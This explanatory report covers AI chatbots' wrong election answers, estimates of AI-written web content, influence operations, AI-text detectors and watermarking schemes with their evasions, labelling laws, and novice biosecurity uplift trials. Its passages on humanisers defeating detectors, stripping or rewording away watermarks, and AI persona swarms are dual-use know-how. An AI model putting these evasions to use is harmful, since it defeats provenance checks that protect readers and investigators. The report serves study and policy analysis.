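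Voters could also get false information from a chatbot that nobody had tried to manipulate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) describes a test in which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about practical details of voting. Of the answers collected in October, 14% were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web.

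These answers are synthetic misinformation, though nobody meant them to deceive. A wrong deadline harms a voter just as much whether someone planted it or the chatbot relied on last year's rules, but the remedies differ. Anthropic and OpenAI can ban the accounts behind an influence operation, while fixing outdated answers requires current official information and a chatbot that directs people to it. Errors also reach people more easily than propaganda does, because the voter asked for the answer. In an AP-NORC poll before the election, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The test of seven chatbots does not show how many voters received a wrong answer or acted on one.

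### How much of the web models write

People have often treated predictions that machine-written text would overrun the web as predictions of deception. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol predicted in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The actual share is much lower, although estimates vary with what researchers count.

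*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pew Research Center (2026) examined only English-language pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied newly published websites. Russell and colleagues (2026) counted tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads, in web text that had passed a quality filter.

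| Estimate | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, August 2026, including AI-edited text | About 24% |
| Pew Research Center | Existing English-language pages, July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The pages in that sample published since ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025, including AI-assisted text | About 35% |
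| Russell and colleagues | Tokens in quality-filtered web text, August 2026 | 31.1% |

New pages have a higher AI share than all existing pages because many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain. Both teams used a detector called Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues combined it with a second detector and adjusted for the text that detectors miss or wrongly flag. Pew reported the share that its detector flagged. Differences in method can change the estimate by more than a factor of two, so no single percentage should be treated as settled.

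None of these figures measures deception. A dog-walking business that has a model tidy its home page adds to the AI total, as does a newspaper that uses a model to draft an honest weather report. But the academic articles that the "International Burke Institute" stole would count as human writing, as would everything that DCWeekly copied before September 2023. A detector estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text, but it can't show whether the claims are true or whether the publisher is who it says it is. Mahasenan (2026), in *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds*, reports that Dolezal and colleagues found no fall in factual accuracy as the AI share rose.

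Much of this text is also on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. In the least connected group, 27.5% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected. The two least connected groups accounted for almost 79% of the growth since the end of 2021.

### Supply, demand and distribution

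That pattern fits the argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Simon, Altay and Mercier thought fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because a shortage of false content had never limited misinformation. People could already find as much of it as they wanted, but most got their news from familiar outlets, and a small minority with strong views consumed most of the misinformation. Adding to the supply would therefore change little unless demand rose or someone found a better way to deliver it. They also doubted that better writing would matter much, since propagandists could already write plausibly and their keenest readers were not demanding. They found only weak evidence that personalising messages helped, and later persuasion experiments have mostly supported that view.

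A comparison with Russia's Internet Research Agency supports their case. During the 2016 American election, the agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. An estimated 126 million people saw its content on Facebook alone, and researchers still disagree about whether this had any effect. LKM Company's 8,913 articles equal about nine weeks of that output, but the French agency still lacked readers. Across Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media that already had an audience.

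Deception may not be the main use of AI in propaganda. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study from Taiwan and India (not the DCWeekly paper of the same title), found that Indian political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious. They wanted to persuade people, and hiding the AI would have increased their legal and reputational risks.

But supply and distribution are less separate now than this argument assumes. In 2023, models mostly produced text that people then had to distribute. A chatbot now delivers its own text to people who have asked for it, and an agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself, can also run the accounts that spread its posts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) warns about this use of agents. It describes groups of AI personas that keep a stable identity and memory, join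 real communities, vary what they write and adjust it according to how people respond. Such personas could make a fringe opinion look popular without any single post going viral, and their differences would make them harder to spot than copies of one message.

Parts of this already exist. The Iranian exile operation used a shared agent with long-term memory, and the Malaysian platform made its fake accounts behave like ordinary ones for a while before using them. Anthropic found no evidence that either had spread to a wider public. The warning in *Science* plausibly describes what agents could do, but these two cases don't show a swarm changing public opinion.

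They can't rule it out either, because company reports contain only the operations that a company has found. Operators who are refused may also switch to another model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. According to OpenAI, the strategy for those operations emphasised Chinese open-weight models that the operators run on their own computers. No AI company would see that use, so a social media platform would have to detect such an operation from the behaviour of its accounts.

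## Can AI-written text be detected or marked?

Even when no AI company can see which model an influence operation uses, anyone can examine the text it publishes. There are three ways to tell whether a model wrote a text. A statistical test measures how predictable the wording is. A classifier is trained on many examples of human and machine writing to tell them apart. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer's software adds as the model writes, so that other software can recognise it later. Anyone can run the first two on any text, but a watermark helps only if the developer added one.

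### Measuring predictability

One statistical test for AI-written text runs the text through a language model and averages how improbable its tokens are. If the text is very predictable, the test classifies it as machine-written. The test is based on a difference in word choice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and mostly picks likely ones, while people more often choose words that the model would have rated unlikely.

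This method's weakness is that some people write predictably. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. People with small vocabularies rely on common words, which made the detectors more likely to classify their essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer, so an honest student could avoid a false accusation by using ChatGPT.

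Binoculars, a later open-source test, compares how unlikely a text is under one model with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under that same model. This helps keep machine text from passing as human just because its subject is unusual. Such tests now mostly trail commercial classifiers. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave the highest score, 0.982, to Pangram, a commercial classifier. GPTZero, also commercial, came second with 0.909, and Binoculars was in the lower half.

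### Classifiers and chatbots as detectors

To build a classifier, a developer trains a model to tell human texts from machine texts. The model can learn to recognize writing habits that have little to do with predictability. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives as examples the frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly".

General-purpose models have recently caught up with these specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and a fixed set of instructions, with no examples, search or other tools. The models had to estimate how much of the prose and how many of the ideas came from an AI, and quote their evidence. The main comparison used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. Pangram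 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each found 97% of the fully AI-written texts, with a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

That false-positive rate rests on very few errors. Among 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. If the true rate were 0.04%, a sample of this size would still produce no more than one error about one time in ten. The researchers also left out human texts in other languages because they suspected machine translation. One co-author works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind, though other teams have found similarly low rates for Pangram. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 web pages from a control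 period with hardly any machine text, and it flagged two.

The bias against non-native writers has probably shrunk too. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the version of Pangram released in May 2026 wrongly flags their writing as AI-generated less often than earlier versions did. Detection is still weaker in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine text, about twice as much as the open detector they used for most of their study.

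General-purpose models have quickly become better at detecting AI-written text. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. They also found GPT-6.1 Sol much cheaper than Pangram, at $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376. In May 2026, when somebody accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether it had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early, although the accusation did not hold up.

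### From error rates to accusations

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by a model. A detector with 97% recall will catch 970 of the AI-written essays, but the number of students wrongly accused depends on its false-positive rate on the other 9,000.

| False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970 | 90 | About 92% |
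| 0.01% | 970 | About 1 | 99.9% |

A false-positive rate of 1% means 90 false accusations in a single round of essays. A student who writes 40 essays over a degree would have about a 33% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 0.4% at the lower rate. Both percentages assume that errors are random. If errors fall mainly on people with a particular way of writing, as they did in 2023, those students face a much higher risk than the average.

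A clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag. Pangram labelled as fully human 26.5% of the social science abstracts and 45.2% of the health science abstracts that a model had rewritten. The share varied strongly with the version of the model, so a detector that works well this term may miss more next term. If the university's detector missed 45% of the AI-written essays, nearly every flag could still be correct, but almost 5% of the essays it cleared would be AI-written, compared with 10% of all essays.

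People who want to avoid detection can use *humanisers*, tools that reword machine text so that it looks less machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most of Pangram's high scores disappeared after such a rewrite.

### Writing that is partly human

The scientific abstracts raise a harder problem, because "AI-written" has no agreed meaning when a person and a model have both worked on a text. Desai and colleagues labeled human text as AI prose if a model had polished it at all, even in a dataset whose lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after more extensive editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on the polished texts. Claude Fable 5.2, their most accurate model, correctly classified 81% of the polished texts, compared with 96.5% of the fully AI-written ones.

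A university that also tries to catch partial AI use will make more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI. Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as a positive. GPTZero's rose tenfold when they also accepted its less confident answers.

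If a student instead takes an argument from a model and writes it out in their own words, there is no machine prose to find. The borrowed ideas may still be detectable. When people wrote stories from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised those ideas in 98% of the stories, though Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. The result may not extend to essays on a set question, where many students have the same ideas anyway.

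Detection also depends on the length of the text. The documents in the main comparison averaged 751 words, while influence operations often produce tweets and short comments. A fifteen-word comment about an electricity bill may contain nothing that shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Naming the lab behind a text

If a detector can recognise machine writing, it may also recognise which machine. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and then asked five models to name the source without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable 5.2 reached 99.8%. (The same models could often name the human author of a human text, which is a different kind of threat.)

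The models gave fairly consistent explanations. They associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and" in lists, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and invented sources. They could rarely name the exact version. Fable 5.2 identified it for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Accuracy was far lower for the other eight labs, at 35% for Fable 5.2 and 20% for Opus 5.5. The most accurate detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that the developers of both had trained models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation, which can pass on a style. For most other open-weight models, the detectors cited few of Claude's characteristic traits, so they seem to have named Claude because it was familiar.

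These errors can mislead people investigating propaganda. An investigator who sees "Claude" in the result might ask Anthropic to find the account responsible, when the operators had run Kimi on their own machines and no such account existed.

### How a watermark works

Watermarking adds a deliberate signal to the text, so detection doesn't have to rely on this kind of guesswork. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes with each token. In the simplest version the model may use only green tokens, but *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that this can spoil the text where there is only one sensible next word. The softer version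 adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. The model then favours a green token over an equally good red one, but can still choose a red token that is clearly right. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a larger bonus makes the watermark harder to remove but lowers the quality of the text.

Someone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If the text has no watermark, each token is green with probability γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. A text of *T* tokens should therefore contain about γ*T* green ones, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count, *G*, is above that expectation:

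*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

If half of the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. For a text with 130 green tokens, *z* is therefore 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would reach that count by chance about once in 75,000 times. Whoever runs the test can set the false-positive rate in advance by choosing a threshold for *z*. With a classifier, they have to measure that rate on human texts and hope that later texts are similar. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so a text that repeats one phrase many times can score too high.

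The formula also shows why short and mixed texts are hard to detect. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the green share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.9, a score that about one in 25 unmarked texts would reach by chance. If a person wrote half of the 200-token text, the expected green count drops to about 115, because only the model's half has extra green tokens, and *z* falls to 2.1.

An investigator can sometimes get round the length problem by testing short texts together. The Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 would now receive watermarked text, but each tweet would be too short to test alone. If an investigator combined all 50, at 40 tokens each, and 65% of the tokens were green, *z* would be above 13. This only works if the investigator already suspects that the accounts belong together.

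### SynthID in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, uses a tournament instead of a bonus. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's predictions. It uses the key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score, then pairs the candidates off and keeps the higher scorer of each pair until one is left. Likely words appear among the candidates more often, so they still win more often. A detector with the key can check whether the words in a text have higher scores than expected by chance.

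Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality in live use by marking some of Gemini's answers and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. This is a fairly rough measure because most users never rate an answer, but Anthropic says that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* dates SynthID's use in Gemini to 2024.

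Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models. Some critics objected that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. According to Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, although six of the older ones may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice. The watermark contains no information about the user. Anthropic's detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers.

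Outsiders without the key can't easily confirm that a watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used a published test for a watermark's side effects on a model's word choices. It worked on a small open model that he had marked himself, but in ten set-ups it never found a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one. One possible reason, which he demonstrated, is that SynthID leaves a token unmarked if the few tokens before it have already occurred together. If the software also counts occurrences in the user's prompt, this rule can turn off the watermark for the word choices the test examines.

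A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's choices and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some versions of the test far more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under Desyatirikov's own plan. An unwatermarked model from another developer later showed a shift just as large. For now, the public largely has to rely on developers' own claims about their watermarks.

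### What a mark can't establish

A watermark needs places where several words would do equally well. Anthropic gives an example without that choice, a sentence about Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than fiction or opinion.

If Claude only corrects an essay's punctuation, the detector will probably find nothing, because almost all of the words are still the author's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) and Anthropic's own help page both say that proofreading could trigger a detection, but this depends on how much Claude changes. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a journalist who writes an article in Ukrainian and has Claude translate it into English will publish marked text, even though all the reporting is hers.

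A watermark or a classifier's flag can help show where a text came from, but it isn't evidence that the text is false. Readers who treat a mark as a warning could distrust a hospital's accurate heatwave advice because a model translated it, and believe an invented story about the hospital because a person wrote it. Detection could help establish whether letters from forty residents all came from one model, but even then the residents may only have wanted help with their spelling.

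The largest gap in watermarking is open-weight models. Raschka notes that a watermark of this type needs no retraining, because the software adds it while the model is choosing words. This makes it easy to add, but anyone running an open-weight model can use software that leaves it out. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark from their weights alone, so changing the software doesn't remove it, but people who can retrain a model to remove its refusals may be able to remove the watermark too. An unmarked model can also reword text from a marked one. Raschka points out that, without knowing which words carry the signal, it would have to change a great many of them, which might make the writing worse.

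### Labelling duties in Europe, China and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, this requirement applies from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt.

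Article 50 separately requires organisations and professionals to disclose when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Purely personal use, such as homework, is also exempt, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). LKM Company, the French agency behind about 70 fake local news sites, would probably now have to label its articles or show that it had a genuine editor, but a covert operation abroad is unlikely to label its text.

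The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary and had about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. They must also offer a free detector, but for text they may restrict it to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead the public. In June, the Code also described methods that work without a mark, such as classifiers, as not yet mature enough to satisfy the law. Desai and colleagues published their results five months later, and their near-zero false-positive rate weakens this assessment for long, wholly machine-written text, but much less for text that someone has edited or disguised.

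Open-source systems must also comply with Article 50, but the article doesn't explicitly cover a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require more of the companies that spread text. AI services must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell readers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A user may ask for text without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. This creates a risk for anonymous writers that the European rule avoids, because a watermark like Claude's does not identify who received the text.

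California's AI Transparency Act, which an amendment delayed from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to mark images, video and audio, but it does not cover text. Another California law, in force since July 2019, does cover some written conversations. It forbids people to conceal that a bot is artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote.

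## Does a language model help novices do something dangerous?

Labels and watermarks can show readers where a text came from, but someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions already knows that. The risk depends on whether they can follow the instructions and whether they could have managed without them. Sceptics stress the second question, arguing that textbooks, journals and YouTube videos already explain a great deal of biology, so a model may only save a determined person some time searching.

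Uplift trials test this question by giving all participants internet access and giving a randomly chosen half access to a language model as well. Most of the debate concerns biology, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a conventional weapon. Many trials recruit novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, on the theory that lack of skill is the main barrier for them.

### Early studies of plans on paper

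In the first well-known test, in 2023, Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students without scientific training spend an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. The test had no comparison group that spent the same hour with a search engine, so it couldn't show what the chatbots had added.

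Two studies in 2024 compared people with and without access to a language model. At RAND, Mouton and colleagues had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans were about equally bad in both groups. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' answers were more accurate by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results were reassuring at the time, but the models were much weaker than later ones, and neither study tested whether people could carry out the laboratory work.

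### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it, chose methods with dual-use potential and left out overtly hazardous material. To get a question right, a person or model must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, so a score below 50% can still be impressive.

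Expert virologists average about 22% on a virology test that lets them use the internet but not a model. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts.

These scores show what a model can do when an expert has written the question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with that knowledge. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of difficult biology tasks that needed only a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with models. The other 47 could program,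 and most of them did one coding task each, either with models or without. Participants with model access could consult several of the best models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the later part of the study, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, as did those without models.

The models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which put them above the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still scored higher on general molecular biology, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

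In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with language models got just over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for novices without them. That is a large effect, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate, but they still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues say the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which measures the increase in right answers relative to wrong ones, here from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for every four or five wrong.

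Models brought no gain in only one set, on designing a virology experiment, where the researchers had given every participant the key published paper. Novices with the internet alone scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that models help people find the right source, so they help less once everyone has it. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and models refused some requests.

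Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On the general molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The novices did better than the models on only a few question sets, most clearly on a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. However, some participants had found those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early.

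Novices also struggled to tell good answers from bad. When model users said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than in a quiz, because someone who is wrongly sure of an answer may spend a week on an experiment that can't work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which began in June 2025. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or used much shorter tasks. The 153 people recruited for this trial around Boston were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, randomly gave 77 of them the internet and models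 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The developers had switched off the safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the work needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, they worked with a virus that can't replicate by itself and is simpler to produce than influenza. The staff told them what to achieve and left them to choose the methods and materials. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

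Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the main question was how many people would complete all three.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the stand-in virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

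Four of the 77 people with models (5%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (7%). For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they knew them. The median forecaster expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, came closest with 16% and 8%.

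The five people who succeeded without a model had little experience and no teacher, and they learned to do the work in eight weeks from ordinary web pages and videos. But Active Site had supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and had simplified some of the work, so completing the sequence was much easier than setting up a laboratory and making a dangerous virus from start to finish.

### How to read the result

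The risk ratio divides the success rate in one group by the success rate in the other:

risk ratio = (4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups did equally well. Taken alone, 0.79 suggests that people with models were 21% less likely to succeed, but with so few successes, chance could easily have produced it. If one more person in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 0.99. With two more, it would have been 1.18, and the models would have seemed to help.

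Hong and colleagues therefore give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the interval covers success rates with a model from about 1.6% to about 17%. Within that range, the models could greatly reduce people's chances of success or more than double them.

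So the lack of a significant difference does not show that models made no difference. Forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with a median forecast of 27% for people with models. But they forecast 12% for people without models, and the ratio of the two, 2.25, is inside the interval. The trial therefore can't exclude the relative advantage they expected from models.

The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the sequence, but fewer participants succeeded than planned. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

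### Signs of a smaller effect

The clearest sign that models helped came from growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (a risk ratio of 1.25). If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is a little less reliable, because excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that randomisation created. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts.

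Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a language model would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence alone, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also drew on the other tasks, where language models seemed to help. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but it does make a very large effect unlikely.

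The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the model group got that far. The exception was the final step in assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps.) The 21 results are not independent, because someone who gets ahead early in a task will usually still be ahead several steps later, so together they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. In a separate analysis of how far people progressed, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

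Partial progress could matter a lot outside a trial, because participants had to stop after eight weeks and someone working privately could continue. But a model that quickly gets people to a step they can't complete hasn't made them dangerous. The trial can't show which case is more common.

### Why the model's knowledge did not carry over

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A cook can read that dough should feel elastic and still not recognise that texture by touch. Many biologists think tacit knowledge separates someone who has read about an experiment from someone who can do it. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because a video shows movements that text can only describe.

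More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Following a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. The cell results support their view of how quickly novices can learn such skills. They don't show that those skills are enough, and only 12% to 18% of participants produced the stand-in virus.

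Models also gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method from several options, which a model could in principle have worked out from the information supplied. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks show that they often used the wrong ones.

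The reanalysis gives a different picture of where people failed:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started in the model group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people, 29 chose correctly, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the practical work. If all 56 had chosen correctly and only 12 had succeeded, the failure rate for the practical work would have been almost 80%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure, because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway. Even so, much of the failure that people had blamed on poor manual skill happened earlier, when participants made their choices on a screen.

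The novices had little chance of catching these mistakes. An expert may see that a bad recommendation makes no sense, or ask a better second question, but a novice has to try it to find out. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping much, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training before being assigned to groups, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a problem. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models do better alone than when novices use them. However, participants in the laboratory trial who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025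 answered badly written questions poorly, which suggests that the quality of people's questions mattered more than the number.

A written test therefore measures roughly the most a model can offer, while a laboratory trial measures how much of that a beginner can use. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from examples of models' answers that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Given the laboratory results, that conclusion looks premature for the novices and models of 2025. The results are weaker evidence about someone with more time, stronger motives or better models.

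### Evidence on newer models

Better models may remove some of these obstacles. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled poorly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. It might, but people who got correct advice at one stage would still have to do the practical work that follows, and at least 17 people in the 2025 trial failed at that work despite having the right materials and method.

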